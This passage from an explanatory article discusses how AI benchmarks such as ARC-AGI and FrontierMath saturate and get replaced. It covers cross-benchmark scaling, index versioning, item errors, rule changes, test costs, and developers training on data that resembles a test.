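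The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through others that overlap with both. To ensure enough overlap, the team left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. The team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

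On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of 10 points. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, a gap of 24 points. The difference between two models can therefore look much smaller on a saturated test than on a harder one. The public index uses the same method with different units. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reports a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

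The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is clearly not true. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test with images. The estimated difficulty of new tests is also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

Artificial Analysis, the ranking company that dropped SWE-Bench Pro, combines several tests into an index and numbers each version of the index. If an index is a plain average, a model that scores 90%, 50% and 40% on three tests gets 60. If the first test is then replaced with one on which the model scores 30%, its index score falls to 40. Comparing models across such a change requires running the older ones on the new test and recalculating their index scores.

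Choosing the replacement may be harder than calculating comparable scores. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

### How long replacements last

The first ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the benchmark's private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Its successors remained difficult for a much shorter time, as did Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

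OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December scored 37.6%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The figures for FrontierMath Tier 4 come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

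| Test | Came out | Best score near launch | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 37.6% (December 2025), 92.5% (July 2026), 95.8% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 30.2% (July 2026), 99.95% (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) |

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September, 14 months after launch. Less than a year earlier, Ho and colleagues had estimated that the hardest tests were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected they were overestimating the difficulty.

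Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from a change in the test conditions. The standard set-up preserves only the notes a model writes between moves. Alongside the GPT-6 results, ARC Prize introduced a second set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. This raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

The choice of set-up can change which model leads. ARC Prize's main table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But with the standard set-up, Fable led 79% to 70.3%, according to two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

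These dates apply only to the leading models. In October 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. For developers of smaller models, ARC-AGI-2 is still about the right difficulty and ARC-AGI-3 is mostly too hard.

### What can go wrong with new items

New items bring new errors, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierMath's final score comes from a revised version of Tier 4. LiveCodeBench's makers had to generate many of the hidden checks for LeetCode problems with GPT-4 Turbo, because LeetCode doesn't publish its own. Errors in new items can make a test look harder than it is, and linking the old and new tests by total scores will count those errors as difficulty.

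A benchmark's rules may also change while its version number stays the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that on April 14, 2026, a few weeks after launch, the organisers changed how they score ARC-AGI-3. They had compared systems with the second-best person on each level and now use the median person, which is an easier standard. They also updated several of the games. This hardly affects the score history of the leading models, which were all below 1% at the time, but a similar change later could matter a good deal.

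Developing new items carefully is expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and had programs play each game at random for up to a million steps to make sure luck alone couldn't beat the later levels. It also tested the games on about 500 members of the public, paying $115 per 90-minute session, which comes to about $57,500 before bonuses if each person came once. Linking versions adds to the cost because someone has to run older models on the new test. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

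Fresh items may not stop developers from preparing for a test. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, solve them and train on the solutions. The private puzzles would then be new but familiar in kind. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. It reports that Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI data, but doesn't show how much this improved its score. The foundation recommends making private items clearly different in kind from public examples. That would better test how systems handle something new, but make public and private scores harder to compare.

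Refreshing a test also doesn't fix a poorly chosen task. Scores on new programming contest problems are still weak evidence of how well a model maintains a large program. ARC Prize says that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.
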